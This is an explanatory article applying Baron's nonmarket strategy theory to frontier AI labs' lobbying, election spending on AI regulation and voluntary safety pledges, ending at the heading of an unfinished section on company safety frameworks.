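# Nonmarket strategy theory and the political operations of frontier AI labs

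## Baron's theory of market and nonmarket strategy

Nonmarket strategy is the part of a company's planning that deals with governments, courts, activists, the press and the public, as opposed to customers, suppliers and competitors. It includes lobbying, campaign donations, lawsuits over regulations, talks with protest groups and public promises of good behavior. Business schools have taught the subject since the 1990s, largely as the Stanford economist David Baron formulated it. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), now do most of these things. They lobby legislatures, publish safety pledges and argue for particular laws, and money from the industry goes into elections. Baron's theory can be used to examine how these activities fit together and how they affect the business of selling AI.

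### Two environments

Baron set out the core of the theory in "Integrated Strategy: Market and Nonmarket Components" (*California Management Review*, 1995). He divided a firm's environment in two. The market environment consists of dealings through markets or private contracts, such as sales, loans and job offers. These dealings are voluntary and involve an exchange of money or property. The nonmarket environment consists of the social, political and legal arrangements that shape the firm's dealings outside markets and private contracts. A firm often has no choice about taking part in these, since a legislature can regulate it or an activist group can call a boycott without its consent. Outcomes depend on majority votes, due process and public opinion rather than prices.

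A market strategy is a pattern of actions meant to improve the firm's economic performance through what it makes, buys and sells. A nonmarket strategy is a coordinated pattern of actions in the nonmarket environment meant to improve the firm's overall performance. Baron mainly recommended that managers plan the two together so that each supports the other, which he called an integrated strategy. Many companies have both kinds of strategy but don't integrate them. For example, a company's lobbyists may not learn about a product until engineers have designed it, sales staff have priced it and a senator has complained about it.

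Baron argued that nonmarket strategy matters more in industries where government, rather than the market, controls a firm's opportunities. For example, a drug company, which cannot sell a pill until a regulator approves it, needs a nonmarket strategy more than a maker of garden furniture does.

Firms also differ in what Baron called nonmarket assets, which help a firm in politics and are hard for competitors to copy. These include expertise in dealing with officials, access to them, and a reputation for responsibility. As in ordinary business strategy, an advantage lasts only if rivals can't easily reproduce it. Firms also have to maintain these assets. *The Nonmarket Strategy System*, Baron's companion article in MIT Sloan Management Review the same year, gives the example of the drug company Merck, whose pricing policy a US Senate committee praised in 1991. Two years later, the Clinton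 administration stepped up its criticism of drug prices, and Merck offered a new plan to limit increases.

### Politics as something firms change

Baron thought it a mistake for managers to treat the law as fixed and plan around it, because laws and regulations come out of contests among interested parties, including firms. A firm that takes the rules as given leaves others to write them. In the MIT Sloan Management Review article, he wrote that nonmarket forces can close off new markets, limit price increases and raise the costs of competing. They can also open markets, reduce regulation and handicap rivals. In one of his later cases, Kodak used political pressure to try to break into the Japanese retail market for photographic film. By Kodak's account, the barrier was political, so a better or cheaper film would not have removed it.

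A market success mostly benefits the firm that achieved it, but a political success often benefits every firm in the industry, including those that did nothing. Suppose ten equal companies would each gain $10 million from the repeal of a rule, and the campaign for repeal would cost $20 million. The industry as a whole would come out $80 million ahead, but any company that paid for the campaign alone would lose $10 million, so each would rather that another company paid. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and Baron took it from Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. Trade associations are one solution, since they split the cost among their members. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, American law allows competitors to lobby together even though they could not legally agree on prices.

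Free-riding weakens when a rule affects firms unequally, because a company with a large private stake may find it worthwhile to act alone. Baron's *Integrated Market and Nonmarket Strategies in Client and Interest Group Politics* (1999) formalizes this with a model of an industry facing a regulation that hits some firms harder than others. A legislature sets the strictness of the regulation by majority vote, and firms can offer legislators support that depends on how they vote. In one setting, which Baron called client politics, only the firms lobby the legislature. In the other, an environmental group competes with them. Mathematically, "integrated" means that the solution must be an equilibrium in both the product market and the legislature, so no firm can do better by changing its conduct in either, given what the others do. What a firm will spend on votes depends on how much the regulation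 would cost it in the market, and its position in the market depends on the regulation that the votes produce.

A firm can also recruit allies, and Baron calls the pool of potential allies the rent chain, by analogy with the value chain of business textbooks. A rent here is what someone earns from an arrangement beyond what they could earn elsewhere. Employees, suppliers, distributors and host towns may all earn rents from a company's success, and all of them lose if a law harms it. One case Baron analyzed at length was a proposal to end tax credits on foreign leases, which Boeing used in selling airliners. A supplier of parts for those airliners has a reason to write to Congress about a tax provision it will never use, and it may well be in a district where Boeing has no plant.

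### The four I's

Baron's checklist for a political problem covers four things: issues, institutions, interests and information. Issues are the questions in dispute. Institutions are the bodies that will decide those questions and the procedures they follow. Interests are the people and groups with something at stake, and information is what each of them knows or believes about the consequences.

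Some of the list's usefulness lies in its details. On institutions, Baron noted that a majority is always enough to defeat a bill, but passing one can require more, as when supporters have to overcome a filibuster in the US Senate. A company that wants to keep the law as it is therefore has an easier job than one that wants a new law. He also advised analysts to count officeholders as part of their institution rather than among the interests, even though officials may have policy preferences of their own.

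### Calgene's tomato

Baron's main example in the *California Management Review* was Calgene, a small Californian biotechnology company. Calgene had engineered a tomato that softened slowly, so growers could leave it on the vine longer and still ship it. It was to be among the first genetically engineered whole foods offered for sale, and the US government had no process for approving them.

The lack of a regulator, which another company might have welcomed, was a problem for Calgene. Without an official finding of safety, grocers and shoppers had only the company's word, and opponents of genetic engineering were already campaigning. So Calgene lobbied for an approval process and gave regulators its own test data.

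In the checklist's terms, the issue was whether the tomato was safe to eat and who should make that judgment. The main institution was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with the Department of Agriculture overseeing field trials. The interests included Calgene, other biotechnology companies, food processors worried about their brands, and activists. Calgene had a large advantage in information because nobody else had studied the tomato so closely. By handing over the data, it put its research, a market asset, to political use.

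To tell which plant cells had taken up the new gene, Calgene's scientists had attached a marker gene that made cells resistant to an antibiotic. Calgene then asked the FDA to review the marker gene under the rules for food additives, a slower procedure than seeking an informal opinion. The review could delay the company's own launch, but it offered two possible benefits. The public might trust a tomato that had passed a stricter test, and if the FDA accepted that marker genes belonged under the additive rules, competitors might have to go through the same procedure. Economists call the second effect "raising rivals' costs", which means gaining an advantage through a rule that burdens competitors more than oneself.

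Calgene faced a free-rider problem throughout. It was paying to create an approval process that would serve every company with an engineered crop. The food-additive petition can be seen as partly a way to make the other companies pay too, though an imperfect one. An American food-additive regulation does not apply only to the company that requested it, so a rival using the same marker gene in the same crop could rely on Calgene's clearance.

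Calgene got its approval in 1994. However, as Hadani and Schuler point out in *But the Emperor has no clothes!* (2025), the tomato was never a commercial success, and Monsanto eventually acquired the company. The case is good evidence that a small firm can help build the regulation that will govern it, but not that doing so is profitable.

### Public and private politics

Baron's 1995 articles deal mostly with decisions made by government. In two papers published in 2001 and 2003 in the *Journal of Economics & Management Strategy*, he paid more attention to pressure that bypasses government. He called this private politics, as distinct from public politics, which runs through legislatures, agencies and courts. In private politics, an activist group tries to change a company's conduct directly by threatening its sales or reputation. The company has to weigh the harm the campaign could do against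 the cost of conceding and the risk that a concession will invite more campaigns.

In *Strategy beyond Markets*, Baron (2016) used Uber as his example of public politics, since the ride-hailing company's opportunities depended on what city and state authorities allowed. His example of private politics was the Rainforest Action Network's environmental campaign against Citigroup over the projects the bank financed. A third example, the Fast Food Campaign, combined the two. Baron also argued that self-regulation, in which a firm sets limits for itself that the law does not require, can make both public and private challenges less likely.

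### Does integration pay?

The theory's advice to managers rests on the factual claim that firms combining market and nonmarket activity well should do better than firms that don't. For a long time, support for this claim came mainly from cases like Calgene and from studies of single industries, such as electric utilities seeking approval for mergers.

*A Review of the Nonmarket Strategy Literature* (Mellahi, Frynas and colleagues, 2015) covered 163 empirical studies of corporate political activity and corporate social responsibility from 2000 to 2014. Of these, 102 reported a positive link with performance. The results for political activity were weaker, and ten of the 18 political studies published between 2010 and 2014 did not find a positive link. The review relied on each study's own interpretation of its results and weighted all studies equally, so its count does not estimate the size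 of any effect. Few of the studies tested integration, which concerns the combined effect of market and nonmarket strategies.

Hadani and Schuler tested this with data on over 2,200 publicly traded US firms from 1998 to 2018, about 19,000 firm-years in total. They used three measures of political activity: spending on lobbying and campaign contributions, "revolving-door" ties (executives who had come from government or left for it), and whether the firm kept an office in Washington. They also used three measures of market activity: spending on research and development, spending on marketing, and attempts to acquire other companies. Pairing each political measure with each market measure gave nine combinations.

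For each pairing the test has roughly this form, where P is the political activity and M the market activity:

performance = a + b·P + c·M + d·(P × M) + controls

The coefficients b and c measure the effect of each activity by itself. If integration adds value, d is positive, meaning that the two activities together are worth more than the sum of their separate effects. Hadani and Schuler estimated d with a method that uses each firm's past values, which lowers the risk of mistaking the effects of success for its causes.

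None of the nine pairings had a statistically significant effect on return on assets, which is profit relative to what the firm owns. The results for market value were mixed. The analysis was run with both activities in the same year, with one or the other a year earlier, and with each firm measured against its industry's average.

| Analysis of market value | Positive pairings | Negative pairings | No significant effect |
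|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Market activity one year earlier | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Political activity one year earlier | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Relative to industry average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With this many tests, a few positive results would turn up by luck. The combination of revolving-door ties and research spending is harder to dismiss because it was positive in all four analyses. Hadani and Schuler put the effect at up to 0.23 of a standard deviation of market value and call it small. Revolving-door ties combined with acquisition attempts were also positive in all four, though they emphasize this result less. Revolving-door ties combined with marketing were negative in all four.

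They more or less admit that their explanations are guesses, but the guesses are reasonable. Former officials carry information between firms and government, and can tell a firm when a policy question is about to open up. Research takes years, so a firm with a long research program is likely to have relevant work ready when the question does open up. Marketing draws attention to a company, and political influence tends to work better when few people are paying attention.

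Hadani and Schuler's finding counts against the simple version of Baron's theory, in which a firm that spends on both products and politics should expect an added benefit from doing both. It is weaker evidence against the careful version, because they observed how much firms spent and concede that they could not tell whether anyone inside a firm had tried to coordinate the two. Their data count a company with a large laboratory and a large lobbying budget as integrated even if the two departments never work together. They also averaged across the whole economy, whereas Baron expected nonmarket strategy to matter most where government controls the opportunities. Hadani and Schuler accept that some industries may be better at integration than others.

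Applying the result to AI labs requires even more caution. The data stop in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit and Anthropic did not exist. Google's parent company was publicly traded for most of the period, but its accounts combine an AI laboratory with an enormous advertising business. Return on assets is also an odd measure for a young company that spends investors' money for years in the hope of a much larger market later. The one robust exception may apply to the labs, since they are research-heavy and former officials are useful to them. But they are also among the most talked-about companies in the world, which should count against them if Hadani and Schuler are right about visibility.

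### The theory and the AI labs

As of late 2026, the open literature contains no clear example of anyone explicitly applying Baron's theory to an AI lab, though one may exist in a management journal or a business-school course. His ideas are common in commentary on the labs, but they appear under other names or without a name.

The most closely related scholarly work is Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), a Brookings working paper on the economics of large, adaptable AI models. They write that a leading AI company might protect its position by buying into neighboring markets, pricing below cost, colluding, and engaging in "corporate political activity to obtain strategic regulation". Baron would also have listed lobbying alongside pricing. But Vipra and Korinek approach the subject as competition economists and ask what antitrust authorities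 should do about these tactics, whereas Baron asked what the firm should do.

In their teaching case *Anthropic and the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Bohlin and Bhardwaj ask business students to analyze a company caught between commercial interests, ethical commitments and national security, and to compare how Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with the government. This is an exercise in nonmarket strategy, although the published description of the case doesn't use the term.

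Journalists and advocates borrow from the theory more loosely, if they borrow from it at all. *Big AI subsidizes the Left*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, accuses the big AI firms of trying to shape the market "through politics as well as products", which could serve as a hostile definition of integrated strategy. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that favors regulation, says in *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that AI companies can no longer oppose every rule and that their next best move is to get into "the driver's seat". Baron makes the same point, that firms can change politics, without the disapproval. Other critics use the term regulatory capture instead, as the AI Accountability Lab does in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*.

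Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI's many deals with companies and foreign governments create parties with a stake in its survival, and that these parties might lobby Washington on its behalf if it got into trouble. They form what Baron calls a rent chain, but his theory also addresses who would pay for the lobbying. A chip supplier or data center builder that wants OpenAI rescued would gain just as much if another partner did the lobbying. The partners most likely to act are those for which OpenAI's failure alone would be a disaster, so the size of each partner's exposure is more informative than the number of deals.

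## Lobbying and election spending by AI labs

AI companies pay lobbyists to talk to American officials. The companies, their executives and their investors also give money to groups that try to influence elections. Much of this spending has gone into a dispute over federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), preemption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025. Baron's four I's help explain why the dispute has lasted so long.

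### Should federal law override state AI laws?

The issue is both whether states should lose the power to regulate AI and what should replace their laws if they do. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that state legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills and enacted dozens. AI companies complain of a "patchwork" of conflicting rules, but a company could want one national standard and still object to a federal law that cancels the state rules without replacing them.

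The institutions include Congress, the president, the courts and the states. In summer 2025, allies of President Trump in Congress tried to suspend state AI laws for ten years through a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision at the last minute. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light regulation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* points out, however, that a policy needs an act of Congress to outlast the administration.

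Baron observed that blocking a bill is easier than passing one. This puts the companies at a disadvantage in Congress, where they need a new law passed, but helps them in state capitals, where they may need only a governor's veto to stop a bill they dislike. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a major AI safety bill in 2024 after OpenAI and other companies opposed it.

AI labs sell the same models in every state and would rather comply with one law than with fifty. Federal preemption of state AI laws would help every AI developer, so each has an incentive to free-ride on the others' lobbying. An investor with shares in many AI companies collects more of the total benefit than any single company does, which may be one reason the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has been so active. It paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times what it paid in 2024, according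 to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Opponents of preemption include AI safety groups and state legislators who want to keep their powers.

The labs have most of the technical information. They know what their models can do and what a given rule would cost them, while the government has few people who could check their claims. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Kevin Frazier of the libertarian Cato Institute says that less than 1 percent of AI PhDs go into government. The federal office that tests AI models has an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the office needs $84 million a year to carry out its duties under Trump's AI plan. Politicians probably know more than the labs about voters, though, and voters mattered a great deal in 2026.

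### Reverse federalism

With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI moved much of its effort to the states. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer and a longtime Democratic strategist, called the plan "reverse federalism" when he described it to Politico in spring 2026. OpenAI lobbies a few large states to pass similar AI safety laws, so that together the laws create the national standard that Congress hasn't set. Lehane said he had modeled this on the tech industry's campaign over data privacy, in which lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while federal legislation stalled.

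California and New York adopted rules for AI developers in late 2025 that, according to Politico, largely match OpenAI's preferences. New York's legislature had passed a different bill, the RAISE Act. Lapowsky recounts in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to resemble California's law before signing it. OpenAI then endorsed a bill in Illinois.

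Lehane said governors were especially important to this strategy because they make the final decision and worry that their states could lose AI business under a strict law. OpenAI has also hired Newsom's former chief of staff as a vice president, which gives it access that Baron would call a nonmarket asset. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had outsized influence over the governor's decisions.

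Unlike preemption, reverse federalism can't stop the next state from going further. The Illinois bill already went further by adding mandatory outside audits. A lab that sells one model nationwide may find it simplest to follow the strictest state's law, so each stricter law could raise the standard everywhere. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill anyway. This surprised Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode, who had expected OpenAI to oppose the audits and says it worked to weaken the California and New York laws. Lehane's explanation is that these states were going to regulate AI regardless, so the only question was how, and that fairly strong safety rules could reduce public opposition to AI.

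### How much the labs spend on lobbying

Federal disclosure reports show how quickly the labs have expanded their lobbying in Washington, but they leave out lobbying in state capitals and so miss most of the campaign that Lehane described.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | just under $3 million | $3.1 million |
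| First quarter of 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.56 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, gives OpenAI's 2025 total and its first-quarter 2026 figure. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

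Most of these numbers match the filings. Anthropic (2026) reported $1,560,000 for the first quarter. OpenAI's four quarterly amounts for 2024, as listed on the unofficial website Ithildin, add up to $1.76 million. Anthropic's 2023 figure is less certain because the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts it at $210,000. Anthropic registered to lobby for itself in March 2024, so both figures for 2023 presumably come from outside lobbying firms' reports.

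Outside firms probably also explain a larger discrepancy. In October 2026, the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the amounts The Next Web lists for the three companies in that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. The watchdog probably added the fees that outside firms reported to the totals that the companies reported themselves. A company that files for itself is supposed to include what it pays outside firms, so adding the two can count the same money twice. The upward trend is clear either way, but the $7.5 million isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

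Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, over eight times as much as either lab, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million, nearly double the two labs' combined spending. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million in the third quarter.

Lobbying disclosures also omit some of the services companies buy. Bloomberg Government gives the example of a defense AI company that pays a Washington firm for messaging advice. The firm isn't registered to lobby for that client, so nobody has to report the fee.

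### What each lab lobbies about

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter listed export controls, AI standards, defense procurement, energy, health care and AI's effects on work. It also listed distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*, described them as "two companies with different exposure buying down different risks".

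Hoefer's explanation works well for some of these subjects, where a company's private stake is too large for it to free-ride on others' lobbying. OpenAI is planning enormous data centers, so it cares about infrastructure. Anthropic spent early 2026 in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and no other company was likely to lobby on its behalf.

Copyright fits less well. Musicians, publishers and others have sued both labs for training models on their work, yet Anthropic's own reports for the first half of 2026 don't list copyright. Anthropic may be free-riding, since a favorable copyright law that OpenAI won would also cover Anthropic, or it may have had more urgent problems. Hoefer also said that each lab concentrated its spending on certain subjects. The filings can't confirm this because companies report only their total spending, not the amount for each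 issue.

The three lobbyists Anthropic newly listed in its filings in the first quarter had all worked in government. One had been the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had worked at the Defense Department until the same month. Hadani and Schuler found such revolving-door ties to be valuable in combination with research.

### When the government can take a product off the market

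Baron expected nonmarket strategy to matter most where government controls a company's opportunities. In June 2026, AI labs moved much closer to that position. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for labs to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, so officials can assess cybersecurity risks. OpenAI backed the order and worked on it with the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project.

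Later that month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards built into Anthropic's models. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models and could not restore them until the start of July. Axios reported that government and industry had no agreed scale for judging how serious such a weakness was. One person familiar with the events thought such a scale might have made the controls unnecessary.

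OpenAI negotiated with the government before widely releasing its next model, GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive", while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. So the framework was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had a strong reason to take part because it had just seen a competitor lose two products.

Anthropic's lobbying broadened at about the same time. In the first quarter, it reported contacts with the House, the Senate and the White House. In the second, it added the Commerce and Treasury departments, and the bills it listed by number rose from three to twelve. The controls can't be the whole explanation, because they came near the end of the quarter, when Anthropic's spending was already climbing. According to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), it spent only $360,000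 in the first quarter of 2025, less than a fourth of what it spent a year later. Still, the episode shows why a lab might think lobbying is cheap. Spending $2 million a quarter to keep products on sale is very little for a company worth close to $1 trillion, which is roughly the value Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who paid for the super PACs

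Most election spending goes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Two super PAC networks opposed each other over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First supports stronger safeguards.

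Leading the Future, which most reports link to OpenAI, is connected to the company mainly through individuals. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. (The Brockmans separately gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.) But the actions of executives are hard to separate from those of the company. Lapowsky reports that Lehane helped create Leading the Future, while OpenAI refers questions about the group to the group itself.

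On the other side, much of the money came from Anthropic itself. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the company gave Public First $20 million in February, and Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reported another $20 million in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic's money went to a nonprofit in the network, on condition that it not be used on elections. The money can still help campaigns indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for a group's other work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

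Anthropic also has an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it and can each contribute up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

Reports on the midterms use several totals that are easy to confuse. Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a third figure, $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from the cryptocurrency industry.

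People mix up the two industries partly because Leading the Future copied crypto's methods. Lehane had helped set up Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that spent heavily in 2024. Fairshake built a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who favored regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. If the threat works, legislators change their behavior in advance, and the PAC never has to spend most of the money.

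### Alex Bores and the November results

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group announced its opposition more than a year before the midterms. Bores told Lapowsky that the group's aim was to frighten other legislators away from regulating AI.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, by Stan's account, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks' combined spending on the race. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher.

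The result was somewhat useful to Leading the Future as a warning, since a legislator who had taken on the industry had lost. But Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so the industry didn't gain an ally in the seat. It's also hard to say whether the spending decided the race, because the side with more money lost.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, then became much more cautious. Just before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. This fits Hadani and Schuler's guess that political influence works better when few people pay attention.

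Leading the Future did badly in the races it did enter. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. On election day, voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

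Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White writes that the crypto and AI industries describe the results differently. In crypto, for example, Fairshake's spokesman pointed out that its candidates had won 86 of the 93 races it spent on, about 92 percent.

That figure is very weak evidence of influence, because a group can get a high win rate by backing likely winners. A super PAC that supports 90 candidates, each with a 98 percent chance of winning, can expect about 88 wins even if its spending has no effect. White's breakdown shows roughly this pattern. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. She also found that AI super PACs won every race that was never in doubt, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers.

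Spending in a safe seat can still be worthwhile, since the winner may be grateful and will probably be in Congress for a long time. But we would have to measure that by how the member votes afterward, and the new Congress hasn't met yet.

Public First's reading has problems too, because most Republicans backed by either network lost in a year when Republicans were losing generally. The results therefore can't show that voters preferred Public First's AI policies to Leading the Future's. They do suggest that the industry's money couldn't overcome the unpopularity of data centers. Altman had more or less conceded this in October, when he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

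## Safety pledges as political strategy

AI labs have also promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and hold back any that pose too much risk. No American law required these promises when the labs first made them, and keeping them costs money. But self-regulation can benefit a company in several ways.

A pledge can build a reputation for responsibility, which Baron counted as a nonmarket asset. It can forestall stricter law by convincing people that companies are already dealing with the problem. If legislators act anyway, they may use the pledge as a template, and the company will already know how to follow the resulting law. A pledge can also reassure customers and staff. A hospital may want to know how a lab secures its models before buying access to one, and a researcher who worries about AI may want to work only for a lab that takes the danger seriously.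 Innes and Sam (2008), who studied a voluntary American program for cutting toxic emissions, also list avoiding liability, boycotts and government inspections among the motives.

### How a pledge can forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, worked out when companies can forestall regulation by restraining themselves. In their model, consumers can push for regulation, but organizing a campaign is expensive. If companies restrain themselves enough beforehand, consumers have too little left to gain to justify the expense. The companies deter their opponents by giving them part of what they want, whereas a company usually keeps a rival out of its market by making entry unprofitable, for example by building an oversized factory.

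A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. Suppose campaigners value a strict law at L and a company's pledge at s. A campaign costs them C and succeeds with probability p, and if it fails they still have the pledge. Staying out gives them s. Campaigning gives them, on average, pL + (1 − p)s − C. They therefore stay out if

p(L − s) ≤ C

The left side is the chance of winning multiplied by the improvement that the law would bring over the pledge. Let L = 10 and C = 2. If the campaign has a 50 percent chance of success, a pledge worth 6 is enough to stop it, because half of the remaining 4 is no more than the campaign would cost. A likelier law requires a better pledge:

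| Campaign's chance of success | Smallest pledge that deters it |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0 |
| 50 percent | 6 |
| 80 percent | 7.5 |
| 100 percent | 8 |

The company prefers the pledge if keeping it costs less than the risk it removes. Suppose the law would cost the company 12 and has a 50 percent chance of passing. The expected cost is then 6, plus whatever the company would spend fighting the campaign, so the company gains from any sufficient pledge that costs less than that total. A pledge is often cheaper than a law because the company can choose how to carry it out.

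The campaigners also gain in this example. They get 6 with the pledge, compared with an average of 3 if there were no pledge and they campaigned (half of 10, minus 2). They would rather have the law, but they had only an even chance of getting it.

Maxwell and his colleagues also looked for the effect in data on toxic chemical releases. They used growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies cut their releases in response. This supports the model, although companies may also cut pollution where there are many environmentalists because their customers and employees care about it.

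For AI labs, much depends on s, the value campaigners believe the pledge has. If they expect a lab to break its promise half the time, a promise that would be worth 8 if kept is worth about 4 to them, and they will campaign. One lab's pledge also covers only its own models, whereas a law would cover every lab's. A pledge that forestalls regulation therefore usually needs most of the industry to join, which brings back the free-rider problem.

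### Do people accept pledges in place of laws?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how much they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described voluntary measures by companies and asked again. The descriptions varied in how much recycled plastic the companies would use (30 or 70 percent) and how much of the industry took part (half or all).

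Even modest measures reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and participation mattered more than strictness. In simulations based on these results, summarized by Malhotra (2019), supporters of strict rules prevailed in 68 percent of cases with no self-regulation, 16 percent when the whole industry adopted weak measures, and 4 percent when it adopted strong ones. An industry can therefore get most of the political benefit from a weak pledge if every company joins it.

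Dana and Nadler (2019) studied practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They found that an announcement that companies were changing their ways could increase public support for legislation rather than reduce it, though the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that people learn from the announcement that there is a problem.

The two findings may be compatible because they concern different laws. Malhotra and his colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the companies' measures, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make the companies' own practices compulsory. A pledge could plausibly weaken support for stricter laws while strengthening support for requiring every company to do what was pledged. Both effects would suit a company that wants the law modeled on its pledge.

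Neither study involved AI, and their findings may not apply to it. People understand what 30 percent recycled plastic means, but few can judge a lab's promise to test for dangerous abilities. And if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, a pledge by nine labs out of ten would provide much less than nine-tenths of the protection of a law covering all ten.

### The White House commitments

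In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. The companies undertook to:

- test models with internal and outside experts
- share information about risks
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
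- help people identify AI-generated content
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- study AI's risks to society
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it imposed little on the companies for products they were already selling. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. If they hoped to avoid federal rules, they failed quickly, because President Biden issued an executive order with mandatory reporting requirements that October. President Trump later rescinded the order, while the voluntary commitments stayed in place. The later deadlock in Congress was mostly due to causes other than the pledges.

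*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments. A company received a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

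A zero means that the company published no adequate evidence, not that it broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some of the companies also develop few models, so they have few weights to protect. The study is stronger evidence about whether outsiders could verify the commitments than about whether the companies kept them. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, and two years later outsiders still couldn't verify many of them, or tell whether the companies would have done the same things without promising.

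### Company safety frameworks

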